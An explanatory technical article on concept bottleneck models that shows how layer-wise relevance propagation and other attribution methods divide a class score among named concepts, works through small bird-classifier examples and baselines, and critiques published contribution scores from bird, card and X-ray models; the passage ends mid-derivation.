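# Concept contribution scores in concept bottleneck models: how a classification is divided among named concepts, and whether that helps people decide

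## Concept bottleneck models and the question a contribution score answers

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning classifier that first predicts a list of named, human-understandable attributes of its input, called concepts, and then predicts a class from that list alone. Given a photograph of a bird, such a model might predict yellow underparts, a black throat, a striped wing and the absence of many other attributes, and then use these predictions to classify the bird as a Baltimore oriole. The list is called a bottleneck because the photograph can affect the predicted species only through it. Each concept's contribution score is the percentage of the species prediction that came from that concept.

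Researchers built systems that classified faces and animals by their attributes in 2009, before the name "concept bottleneck model" existed, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to classes soon outperformed them. Furby (2025), in *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, reports 40.5% accuracy for one of the early animal systems and 65.9% for a standard model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the modern form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They showed how to convert an ordinary neural network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty whenever a unit disagrees with its concept's label. Interest has grown quickly since then. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, reviewed more than 100 works on these models, including two from 2020, eleven from 2023 and fifty from 2025.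 Over 80% of these works deal only with images.

### From pixels to concepts to a class

The model can be written as f(g(x)), where x is the input. The concept encoder g turns the input into one number per concept, and the class predictor f turns those numbers into a class. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, x is a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, g reduces it to 112 concept values, and f turns these into 200 numbers, one per species.

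The two parts differ greatly in how easily a person can read them. The concept encoder is a deep network, as opaque as any other. The class predictor for the birds is a single linear layer, which does nothing but multiply and add. For each species it computes

s = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₁₂c₁₁₂

where the c's are the concept values, the w's are weights fixed in training, and b is a constant. The result s is the class score, or logit. The species with the highest score wins, and a standard formula converts the 200 scores into probabilities. Each species has its own constant and its own 112 weights, which makes 22,400 weights in all. Most of the models that Knab and colleagues catalogue have a linear class predictor too, though not all do: for a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used a small network of three layers.

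Concept values come in two forms. The encoder's raw output for a concept can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts that number to a value between 0 and 1, so that a raw output of 4 becomes 0.98, 0 becomes 0.5, and −4 becomes 0.02. By convention, a concept counts as present if this value is at least 0.5. A designer can place the sigmoid between the encoder and the class predictor or leave it out, and this choice affects how the class score is divided among the concepts. With the sigmoid, a concept predicted absent with high confidence has a value near 0, so it adds almost nothing to the class score, whatever its weight. Without the sigmoid, the same concept has a negative value, possibly a large one, which a negative weight turns into a positive contribution, so much of a species' score can come from features the bird lacks.

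### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods, which differ in what the class predictor has to work with.

Independent training trains the class predictor on the true concept labels, each exactly 0 or 1, but when the model is in use, the predictor receives the encoder's imperfect predictions instead. Sequential training removes that mismatch by training the encoder first, then training the class predictor on the encoder's outputs, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error, where λ is a number the designer picks. A large λ keeps the concept values close to their labels. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a middle layer of 112 units.

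Joint training gave the best bottleneck model on the birds, with a class error of 19.9%, against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. A standard network trained without concept labels had an error of 17.5%. Joint training most likely does better than the other two methods because it can adjust the concept values to help predict the species. This also makes leakage possible, meaning that a concept value can carry information beyond what the concept's name describes.

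In these experiments, the sequential and joint class predictors took the encoder's raw outputs. When the team added a sigmoid to the joint model, its error rose to 22.4%. They suspected that squeezing the outputs might make the model harder to train. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, who proposed contribution scores for these models, trained four versions on the same bird data.

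| Training method | What the class predictor learns from | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True labels, 0 or 1 | 77.51% | 96.85% |
| Sequential | Raw encoder outputs | 75.35% | 96.85% |
| Joint, without sigmoid | Raw encoder outputs | 78.75% | 96.12% |
| Joint, with sigmoid | Encoder outputs between 0 and 1 | 75.35% | 94.87% |

The concept accuracies make the model seem better at recognizing concepts than it is. Most concepts are absent from most birds, so a model that always predicted "absent" would already score well. Even with an accuracy of 96.85% over 112 concepts, the model gets three or four concepts wrong in the average photograph.

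### The bird data, and a problem with mallards

The photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 images of 200 bird species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) calls it the standard dataset for studying these models. According to the dataset's technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, its makers gathered the images through Flickr searches, had crowdworkers filter them, and annotated each with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour.

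Those annotations are noisy. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, supplied each one, and where one worker marked a belly as red another might call the same species rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned the data by majority vote: if more than half of the crows had black wings according to the workers, then every crow got black wings. They then dropped every attribute that was present in fewer than ten species, which left 112. Furby and colleagues adopted the same version. (One caution applies to the accuracy figures of both groups. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its pictures overlap with ImageNet, the large image collection on which both groups' encoders had their first training. Some test pictures may therefore not have been new to the encoder.)

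The majority vote produces class-level annotation, in which all images of a species share one concept list. In instance-level annotation, each image has its own list. Radiologists annotated the knee X-rays this way, grading the features of each knee separately. With class-level annotation, the bird dataset needs 22,400 labels, whereas a separate list for every photograph would take more than 1.3 million.

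In this version of CUB, male and female mallards share one concept list even though they look quite different, so some of their labels are wrong. Furby notes that the list includes both a white wing colour, which is right only for males, and brown upperparts, which are right only for females. Every training picture of a female mallard thus pushes the encoder to predict white on a wing that has none. Cropped pictures cause the same problem, because a bird whose legs are out of frame still has a leg colour on its list. Koh and colleagues acknowledged exceptions for hidden body parts and differences of sex and age, but judged the approximation mostly true for this dataset.

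With 200 species and one list for each, an independently trained class predictor is trained on at most 200 different lists, and each list always goes with the same species. It can therefore treat the 112 concepts as a kind of barcode. Because it can fit the data without weighing the concepts as a birdwatcher would, there is good reason to find out how it does weigh them.

### Changing a concept by hand

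Concept bottleneck models first appealed to people more because they could edit the predicted concepts than because the model listed them. In an intervention, a person changes a predicted concept value and the class predictor computes the class again. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an image artefact can set that concept to absent and check whether the predicted severity drops.

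Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with the recorded true ones. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root-mean-square error, on a severity scale from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected whole groups of concepts at once, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups. For class predictors that take raw outputs, no value naturally means "present", so they used the 95th percentile of the outputs seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

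No radiologist or birdwatcher took part in these experiments; the dataset's labels stood in for the expert. Interventions also do not always help. In a joint knee model with a very small λ, putting in the true concept values slightly increased the error, evidently because the model's concept values no longer lined up with the real concepts. Even when an intervention improves a prediction, it does not show that the concept causes the outcome. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve its prediction of arthritis even if swelling only accompanies arthritis and does not cause it.

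### What the list of concepts leaves out

A concept bottleneck model's output shows the concept values and the class, but not how the two are connected. Furby and colleagues print all the concept values from their independently trained model for one photograph of a Baltimore oriole. To the precision shown, 24 concepts have the value 1.0 and the other 88 have the value 0.0. Yellow underparts and black eyes are both at 1.0, and the list doesn't show whether either mattered more than the other for the classification as an oriole.

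Knab and colleagues list as an advantage of these models that users can understand how the concepts contribute to a prediction, provided the class predictor is interpretable. A linear layer is interpretable in the sense that a user could work out the contributions, but they would have to find the right 112 weights among 22,400 and combine each with its concept value. A user can also intervene by flipping one concept at a time and watching the class, but this takes 112 trials for a single photograph, or 6,216 to try every pair. A contribution score spares the user this work. Furby and colleagues obtain it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the class predictor and divides it among the concepts. For the oriole, it attributes about 7% of the prediction to yellow underparts and less than 1% to black eyes.

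A concept bottleneck model raises two separate questions of attribution. The first is how the input led to a concept, such as which pixels led the encoder to predict yellow underparts. Researchers usually answer it with a saliency map, which colours each part of the photograph by its influence on the output. The second is how much a concept counted towards the class, such as how much yellow underparts counted towards "oriole". Contribution scores measure only the second. The class predictor receives a value for each concept and no record of where it came from, so the score would still be about 7% if the encoder had predicted yellow underparts from the bird's eye or from the branch it sat on. Earlier work with saliency maps had looked only at the step from input to concept, and Furby lists the step from concept to class as a gap in the literature.

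Furby and colleagues wanted to fill that gap to help users. They wrote that contribution scores and saliency maps should both help a user concentrate on the most important concepts and form a better mental model of the model's error boundaries. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system behaves, which the person uses to predict what it will do next. An error boundary separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from the decision boundary, which separates one predicted class from another. The paper gives the hypothetical case of a program that predicts hospital readmissions and always errs for young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who has learned this knows when to overrule the program. Furby and colleagues did not test whether the scores and maps help users in this way,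 and named a human study as future work. Contribution scores describe how a prediction came about, and wrong predictions have them just as right ones do, so users must judge from the top-ranked concepts whether a prediction is right.

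## How relevance is turned into a percentage for each concept

Calculating a contribution score takes two steps: working out how much of the class score came from each concept, and converting those amounts into percentages. A small made-up model is enough to follow both. It has five concepts and one linear layer with no constant. Its weights for one species, class A, are 2.0 for yellow underparts, 1.5 for a striped wing, 1.0 for a black throat, −0.5 for small size and −2.0 for a blue crown. In one photograph, the concept encoder predicts that the first four concepts are present, each with a value of exactly 1, and that the blue crown is absent, with a value of exactly 0. The class score is

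s = 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 + 0 = 4.0

### Dividing the class score among the concepts

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with this 4.0 and works backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. They defined it by a condition called conservation, which any formula must meet. Under this condition, the relevances in every layer add up to the classifier's output. Positive relevance means evidence for the class, and negative relevance means evidence against it.

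Conservation by itself rules out very little. Assigning the whole 4.0 to the missing blue crown would satisfy it. Bach and colleagues therefore proposed dividing an output's relevance in proportion to what each input added to the sum. For one linear layer, this gives

Rᵢ = (wᵢcᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ) × R_out

where Rᵢ is the relevance of concept i and R_out is the relevance of the output, here the class score. Researchers call this the basic rule, or LRP-0. The fractions in front of R_out add up to 1 over all the concepts, so the relevances must add up to R_out. Yellow underparts receive (2.0 / 4.0) × 4.0 = 2.0. The striped wing receives 1.5, the black throat 1.0, small size −0.5 and the blue crown 0.

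These are the same five numbers that were added to produce the class score, so on the bird model's single linear layer, LRP only returns the terms of that sum. When the layer has no constant, the denominator and R_out are equal and cancel, which leaves Rᵢ = wᵢcᵢ. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents LRP as a way to extend this transparency of linear models to nonlinear networks.

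The calculation should start from the class score, not the probability computed from it. A sigmoid turns an input of 0 into an output of 0.5, so when the inputs sum to zero, starting from the output would mean dividing 0.5 among them. For this reason, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) starts from the value just before the final function.

### Constants and stabilisers

Most trained layers do have a constant, b, which belongs to no concept. Suppose class A had a constant of 1.0, raising the class score to 5.0. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) treats the constant as an extra input that always equals 1 and has b as its weight. This input receives a relevance of 1.0, which is not passed down any further because the constant has no inputs of its own. The concepts keep their old relevances, which still add up to 4.0, or 1.0 less than the new class score.

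Another option is to leave b out of the denominator and divide the full 5.0 among the concepts. Every relevance then grows by a quarter, so yellow underparts receive 2.5. Percentages calculated from the concepts alone are the same under both treatments, and yellow underparts account for half of the concepts' total.

In an example with a linear classifier, Bach and colleagues instead spread the constant evenly over the inputs. Doing that here would add 0.2 to each of the five concepts. Yellow underparts would then have 44% of the 5.0, and the blue crown, which the bird lacks, would have 4%. That 4% would come entirely from the blue crown's equal share of the constant.

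Many implementations also change the denominator. If the inputs to a unit nearly cancel, their sum is close to zero, and dividing by it can produce enormous or undefined values. The epsilon rule avoids this by moving the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε:

Rᵢ = wᵢcᵢ / (z + ε × sign(z)) × R_out, where z = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the denominator in the example without a constant becomes 4.1. The relevance of yellow underparts falls from 2.0 to 1.95, and the five relevances add up to 3.90. The missing 0.10 is not assigned to any concept, so conservation holds only approximately. In a single linear layer, ε shrinks every concept's relevance by the same factor and so does not change the percentages, but this is no longer true with a second layer.

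### A class predictor with two layers

The class predictors that Furby trained for playing cards and chest X-rays have two linear layers with a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, between them. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A two-layer predictor for the same five concepts might look like this:

h₁ = ReLU(yellow underparts + striped wing)

h₂ = ReLU(black throat − 0.5 × small size)

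h₃ = ReLU(2 × blue crown − yellow underparts)

s = 1.5h₁ + 2h₂ − 2h₃

For the bird in the photograph, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0.5 and h₃ is 0, so the class score is again 4.0. The basic rule now applies twice. At the output, the relevance of each hidden unit is the amount it contributed to the score, which is 3.0 for h₁ and 1.0 for h₂. Each hidden unit's relevance is then divided among the concepts that feed it. Yellow underparts and the striped wing added equal amounts to h₁, so they receive 1.5 each. In h₂, the black throat added 1 and small size subtracted 0.5, for a sum of 0.5. The black throat therefore receives (1 / 0.5) × 1.0 = 2.0, and small size receives (−0.5 / 0.5) × 1.0 = −1.0. If a concept feeds several hidden units, its total relevance is the sum of its shares from each. The five concepts' totals are 1.5, 1.5, 2.0, −1.0 and 0, which still sum to 4.0.

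The unit h₃ outputs zero, so it passes no relevance back. A blue crown would raise h₃ to 1 and cut the class score to 2.0, but the relevances for this photograph don't reflect this effect.

Gradient × input is a quicker way to get the same five totals. It multiplies each concept's value by the gradient of the class score with respect to that concept, which is the rate at which the score rises as the value rises. For the black throat, the gradient is 1 × 2 = 2 and the value is 1, which gives 2.0 again. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the two methods are equivalent in any network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the gradient version has a practical advantage because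 it involves no division and therefore needs no ε.

Setting ε to 0.1 in both layers of the example reduces the total relevance to 3.60. The loss is uneven because adding 0.1 makes a large difference to h₂, whose inputs sum to 0.5, and a small one to h₁, whose inputs sum to 2. The black throat's share of the total falls from 50% to 45.2%, while those of yellow underparts and the striped wing rise from 37.5% to 38.7%. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies an ε of 0.1 at every layer of a network and describes the same damping wherever a unit's inputs have a small sum.

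The activation function between layers also matters. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful results in networks with sigmoids inside them. The rule multiplies by the ratio of a function's output to its input. For a ReLU, that ratio is 0 or 1, but a sigmoid with an input of 0.01 has an output of about 0.5, a ratio of about 50. They suspected that such ratios concentrate relevance on a few inputs. A sigmoid between the concept encoder and the class predictor doesn't cause this problem, because the backward calculation stops at the concept values, before it reaches the sigmoid.

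The hidden units h₁ and h₂ have relevances of 3.0 and 1.0 but no names. In an ordinary image classifier, none of the internal units have names. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) use LRP to measure what each internal channel contributed to a prediction, then collect the images for which that channel was most relevant, so that a person can work out what it detects. For a photograph of a northern flicker, they labelled two of the channels "red spot" and "black eyes", a reading they call subjective. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) take their concepts from a model that matches images with text. To measure a concept's contribution, they mask the channels most important to it, one after another, and record how far the probability of the class falls. A concept bottleneck model needs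 neither procedure, because its concepts are named from the start and it computes the class score from their values.

### From relevances to percentages

There are several ways to turn the relevances into shares. Three of them give the following results for the one-layer model.

| Concept | Relevance | Signed share | Absolute share | Positive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 2.0 | 50% | 40% | 44.4% |
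| Striped wing | 1.5 | 37.5% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Black throat | 1.0 | 25% | 20% | 22.2% |
| Small size | −0.5 | −12.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Blue crown | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A signed share is a concept's relevance divided by the sum of all the relevances, which is 4.0 in this example. Here, signed shares keep the direction of each contribution and add up to 100%, but the positive shares alone total more than 100% and the negative shares offset the excess. Signed shares become hard to read when support and opposition nearly balance. If small size had a weight of −4.4, the class score would be 0.1 and yellow underparts would have a share of 2,000%. With a weight of −5.0, the class score would be −0.5 and yellow underparts would have a share of −400%, even though they still count in favour of the class.

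An absolute share ignores the signs and divides the size of each contribution by 5.0, the sum of their absolute values. It always lies between 0% and 100%, which suits a bar chart, but a reader who sees 10% for "small size" will naturally take it as support for class A. Bach and colleagues considered dividing a classifier's output in this way, but objected that every input then takes the same sign as the prediction, which they thought unrealistic for many classification problems. Printing a plus or minus beside each percentage would solve this for concepts.

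The last column divides the class score only among the concepts that supported it. This corresponds to the alpha-beta rule, a variant of LRP that weights positive and negative contributions separately, with the negative weight set to zero. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) repeats a recommendation to use this variant in layers with ReLUs. But when Furby used it throughout a network on a photograph of people in canoes with a bridge behind them, the saliency maps for "canoe" and "suspension bridge" were the same. A mixture of rules produced different maps, in which the bridge counted for one class and against the other. For the class predictor, Furby chose the basic rule because it passes back both positive and negative relevance.

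The idea of reporting such shares for concepts comes from research on video. Taylor, Hiley and colleagues (2020), in *VADR*, worked with a network that recognises activities from video and audio together, and wanted to show users which of the two contributed more to a decision. Conservation makes this a sensible question, because the relevance in the pictures and the relevance in the sound are parts of one total. Furby and colleagues put the list of concepts in the place of the two media. Furby describes the weighting as similar to the one in *VADR* and adds that, since each concept is a single number, there is no need to correct for one being larger than another. The formula for concept k's share is

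Pₖ = Xₖ / Σₙ Xₙ, where Xₖ = Rₖ / Cₖ

Here Cₖ is the value of concept k, so the formula divides each concept's relevance by its value before calculating the share. On a single linear layer, the relevance is the weight times the value, so dividing by the value leaves only the weight. The percentages for a given species would then be the same for every photograph, except where a concept's value is exactly 0 and the formula is undefined.

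Suppose the encoder in the example gives the blue crown a value of 0.001, as a sigmoid might, instead of exactly 0. Its relevance is then −0.002, which hardly affects the class score, but dividing by 0.001 turns it back into the full weight of −2.0. The signed shares become 100%, 75%, 50%, −25% and −100%, so the blue crown, which the bird does not have, now ties with yellow underparts for the largest share in size.

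The published figures fit this reading of the formula. For the Baltimore oriole, Furby and colleagues report a value and a relevance of 0.0 for "duck-like shape" but a contribution of 0.84%, slightly more than the 0.75% for the bird's black eyes. In models with a sigmoid, dividing by a concept's value makes little difference among the concepts that are clearly present, because their values are all close to 1. It mainly adds absent concepts to the list. Without a sigmoid, the division matters more because the values vary widely and can be negative. Dividing by a negative value reverses the sign, so a concept that raised the class score and one that lowered it can get percentages of the same sign.

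Ancona and colleagues distinguish local from global attributions, using a linear model in which a person's future capital is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The figures 1.05 and 10 are local attributions, which describe the effect of a small change in each investment. Multiplying each figure by the sum invested gives a global attribution, which describes the effect of the investment itself compared with a baseline. The basic rule yields global attributions, and dividing them by the concept values turns them back into local ones. These local attributions still describe how the class predictor weighs the concepts for that species, but they no longer explain the class score for a particular bird.

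### What counts as zero

Under the basic rule, the missing blue crown receives no relevance because the encoder represents an absent concept as 0. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* describes this inability to assign relevance to zero inputs as an obvious bias of the epsilon rule. The crown's absence does matter to class A, since an otherwise identical bird with a blue crown would score 2.0 instead of 4.0.

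If absent concepts had the value −1 instead of 0 and the weights stayed the same, the blue crown would add −2.0 × −1 = 2.0, and the class score would be 6.0. The signed shares would be 33.3% for yellow underparts, 25% for the striped wing, 16.7% for the black throat, −8.3% for small size and 33.3% for the blue crown. The blue crown would move from last place in the ranking by magnitude to a tie for first with yellow underparts.

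Switching to −1 and 1 changes the class score, but halving all the weights and adding a constant of 1.0 restores it. The five concepts then add 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, −0.25 and 1.0, for a total of 3.0, and the constant brings the class score back to 4.0. The two versions give the same score to every possible bird, but the blue crown's share of the concepts' total is 0% in the original and 33.3% in the new version.

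The disagreement disappears once one asks what each version compares the bird with. On a linear layer, a concept's contribution relative to a reference value rᵢ is

wᵢ(cᵢ − rᵢ)

and these contributions add up to the difference between the bird's class score and the score of the reference. The full list of reference values is the baseline. With absent concepts at 0, the baseline is a bird with none of the listed features. With absent concepts at −1, zero lies halfway between absent and present, so the baseline is a bird about which the encoder is undecided on every concept. Zero also means "undecided" in a model without a sigmoid, which is why absent features can earn credit there.

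The average training image is another possible baseline. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) build bottlenecks without concept labels. A language model proposes the concepts, and a model that matches images with text guides the training of the units that represent them. The resulting values have no fixed scale, so no number naturally means "absent". The team rescales each concept to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images, and calculates a contribution as weight × rescaled value.

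A concept value cᵢ with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ is rescaled to (cᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ. Keeping the class scores the same requires changing the weight from wᵢ to wᵢσᵢ. The standard deviation cancels when the two are multiplied, leaving wᵢ(cᵢ − μᵢ), the contribution relative to the training mean.

An absent concept's contribution now depends on how common the concept is. Suppose 20% of the training birds have yellow underparts, 20% have a striped wing, 10% have a black throat, 60% are small and 5% have a blue crown. The average score for class A is then 0.4, and the five concepts have to account for the remaining 3.6.

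| Baseline | Yellow underparts | Striped wing | Black throat | Small size | Blue crown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts absent | 50% | 37.5% | 25% | −12.5% | 0% |
| All concepts undecided | 33.3% | 25% | 16.7% | −8.3% | 33.3% |
| Average training bird | 44.4% | 33.3% | 25% | −5.6% | 2.8% |

The missing blue crown gets only 2.8% in the last row because hardly any bird has one. If half the birds in the training data had blue crowns, its absence would contribute 1.0 instead of 0.1.

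Oikarinen and colleagues show below-average concepts in their charts with the word "NOT" in front. In one example, the model recognises a red-headed woodpecker mainly by "a red head", and the lack of "a rosy breast" adds to its confidence. However, a rescaled value below zero means that the concept's value was lower than in the average training image, so the feature may still be present. The charts stay short because the team keeps most weights at zero. Each class has only 25 to 35 concepts with a nonzero weight, and the rest contribute nothing under any baseline.

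The right baseline depends on what the user wants to know. An all-absent baseline works well for showing which visible features counted most. To explain why the model chose this species for this bird, out of all the birds it might have seen, the baseline must give some credit to absent concepts. If a percentage is printed without its baseline, readers have to guess which question it answers.

### How other attribution methods compare

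LRP is one of several methods for dividing an output among inputs, and on a linear layer the main ones differ only in their baselines. Gradient × input gives wᵢcᵢ, because the gradient of a linear layer is its weight, and it implicitly uses a baseline of zero, as LRP does. Occlusion is in effect an intervention on one concept. It sets that concept to zero and measures how far the class score falls, which is also wᵢcᵢ.

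Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. It averages the gradient for each input along the way and multiplies that average by the input's total change. The user picks the baseline, often zero. On a linear layer the gradient is the same everywhere, so the result is wᵢ(cᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the concept's weight, cᵢ its actual value and rᵢ its baseline value.

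Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to concepts, the method starts from the baseline, switches the concepts to their actual values one at a time, and measures how much the class score changes at each step. It then averages each concept's changes over every possible order. Five concepts have 120 orders, and 112 concepts have about 2 × 10¹⁸². On a linear layer one order is enough, because switching concept i changes the score by wᵢ(cᵢ − rᵢ) in any order. If the concepts not yet switched take values from the training data instead of a fixed baseline, the average change is wᵢ(cᵢ − μᵢ), the same as in the label-free model.

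For the bird models with a linear class predictor, then, these methods all give the same result once the baseline is fixed. With the two-layer predictor, the results differ even when every method uses a zero baseline.

| Method | Yellow underparts | Striped wing | Black throat | Small size | Blue crown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
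| Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Occlusion | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The methods give different results for h₂, where the black throat and small size interact. If the black throat comes first in a Shapley ordering, it raises the class score by 2.0 and small size then lowers it by 1.0. If small size comes first, the unit's input is negative and the ReLU holds it at zero, so small size has no effect and the black throat then adds only 1.0. Averaging the two orders gives 1.5 for the black throat and −0.5 for small size. Occlusion removes each concept while the others are present, so it measures only the effect of adding that concept last. Its results do not add up to the class score, so conservation fails and there is no natural total for a percentage. Depending on the method, the black throat ranks first, ties for first or ranks last among the three supporting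 concepts.

Integrated Gradients agrees with LRP here only because the hidden units have no constants. With a constant, a unit can respond to a combination of concepts. Take a predictor that computes

s = 4 × ReLU(yellow underparts + striped wing − 1) + 2 × black throat

The first term adds 4 if the bird has both yellow underparts and a striped wing, and nothing if it has only one. For a bird with all three features, the class score is 6. Gradient × input assigns 4 to yellow underparts, 4 to the striped wing and 2 to the black throat. These total 10, and the constant inside the ReLU accounts for the remaining −4. LRP-0 gives the same result if it treats the constant as a separate input. Integrated Gradients assigns 2 to each concept, because the ReLU outputs zero for the first half of the path from the baseline. Shapley values are also 2 each, because the 4 goes to whichever of yellow underparts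 and striped wing is added second, and each is second in half of the possible orders. As shares of the concepts' total, gradient × input gives 40%, 40% and 20%, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give 33.3% each.

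## What the scores showed in trained bird, card and X-ray models

Furby and colleagues ran four photographs through four bird models and reported the contribution scores for all 112 concepts. Each model uses VGG-16, a common image network, as its concept encoder and a single linear layer as its class predictor. Furby later extended the analysis to playing cards and chest X-rays, and measured the extent to which relevance was assigned to concepts that were present, across whole test sets.

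### The Baltimore oriole

All four models recognised one of the photographs as a Baltimore oriole. These are some of the shares in three of the models.

| Concept | Independent | Joint, with sigmoid | Sequential, without sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 6.9% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Striped wing | 6.6% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Multi-coloured tail | 6.3% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Grey bill | 6.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
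| Yellow belly | 5.9% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| Black throat | 5.0% | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Small size | 0.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Black eyes | 0.8% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

The independent model predicts 24 concepts as present. An equal split would give each of them 4.2%, and the highest-scoring concept, yellow underparts, gets less than twice that. The top nine concepts together account for half of the prediction. This even spread fits the suspicion that the class predictor uses the concept list as a barcode, since a birdwatcher would need only a few features to name an oriole.

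The ranking still looks sensible. In the independent model, black eyes, small size and a perching shape rank last among the present concepts, and these features do little to distinguish an oriole because many species have them. The top concepts are also similar across the separately trained models. The independent model and the joint model with a sigmoid have the same top five, in a different order, and all five are among the top six in the sequential model.

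However, ranking concepts individually can hide how much related concepts contribute together. No black feature is in the top five in the independent model, but nine of the present concepts describe black plumage, including on the throat, crown, nape and back. Together they account for 35% of the prediction, against 13% for the yellow underparts and yellow belly combined. A user who reads only the top of the list would conclude that the model relied mainly on yellow.

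### Two top-three lists for one photograph

Furby and colleagues report different scores in the main text and the appendix for the same photograph and the same independent model. In the main text, they report white upperparts at 6.04%, a yellow primary colour at 5.83% and a multi-coloured tail at 5.39%, about 17% together, with 38 concepts contributing in all. In the appendix, the top three are yellow underparts at 6.933%, a striped wing at 6.623% and a multi-coloured tail at 6.27%, about 20% together.

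The two lists contradict each other. The main text gives its two largest shares to white upperparts and a yellow primary colour, but in the appendix each has a share of 0.0% and a value of 0.0, which means the model did not detect it. Furby's thesis reprints both lists without comment. The team trained each model three times, so the lists may come from different runs. The appendix is the better source because it gives the value, relevance and share of every concept, so readers can check them against one another.

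Both versions give 38 contributing concepts. In the appendix, these are the 24 present concepts and 14 absent ones, whose relevance is printed as 0.0. The absent ones include a duck-like shape, a brown forehead and a blue crown. They get shares because the formula divides by the concept's value. This hardly matters for the oriole, since the 14 together get only 4.8%.

It matters much more when the encoder's predictions are uncertain. Another of the four photographs shows a herring gull, which the independent model misclassified as a California gull. These are the five concepts with the largest shares.

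| Concept | Value | Relevance | Rank by relevance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black upper tail | 0.24 | 0.021 | 24th | 6.3% |
| Grey upper tail | 0.72 | 0.053 | 7th | 5.3% |
| White upper tail | 0.87 | 0.064 | 2nd | 5.3% |
| Plain head | 0.39 | 0.028 | 20th | 5.2% |
| White forehead | 0.95 | 0.065 | 1st | 4.9% |

The black upper tail ranks first even though the model predicts it as absent and 23 other concepts have more relevance. Its relevance is about 2% of the total, and dividing by 0.24 roughly quadruples it. This ranking is misleading as an explanation of why the model chose "California gull". It is more useful for deciding which concept to correct, because a concept's share reflects its weight, and the weight determines how much the class score changes when a user changes the concept's value.

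The shares don't follow the relevances in the sequential model either. For the oriole, a black under-tail has a relevance of −0.2436 and a share of 4.412%, while yellow underparts have a relevance closer to zero, −0.1877, but a larger share, 5.833%. The printed values don't explain the difference, because both are 1.0. However, the sequential model's class predictor receives the encoder's raw outputs, which can differ greatly even when a sigmoid would turn both into 1.0. If the formula divides by the raw outputs, the output for the black under-tail must have been about 1.7 times as large as the one for yellow underparts.

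The gull photograph can be used as a check because its values are less extreme. In the sequential model, the printed values are 0.1927 for an all-purpose bill and 0.8736 for a white upper tail, which correspond to raw outputs of −1.43 and 1.93. Dividing the bill's relevance (0.0854) and the tail's (−0.0974) by these raw outputs gives −0.0596 and −0.0504. The tail's result is 84.5% of the bill's, and the tail's share (5.1%) is also 84.5% of the bill's share (6.035%).

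### Negative relevance for features the bird has

In the sequential model, yellow underparts have a negative relevance, which should mean that they counted against "oriole", even though they are among the bird's most distinctive features. A yellow back, which the model predicts as absent, has a relevance of +0.1915. The joint model without a sigmoid has the same reversal, but the two models with a sigmoid do not. According to Furby, the reversal occurs for most of the test photographs in the models without a sigmoid.

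Furby and colleagues suggested that these models had learned to rely more on the absence of concepts than on their presence, but they left the cause open. This is plausible because absent features can support a class when there is no sigmoid. However, the reported numbers suggest another explanation, which the team did not test.

The oriole's relevances add up to about 1, in the independent and the sequential model alike. Relevance that starts from the class score should add up to the class score, so the calculation seems to have started from 1 instead. The basic rule then becomes

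Rᵢ = wᵢcᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ

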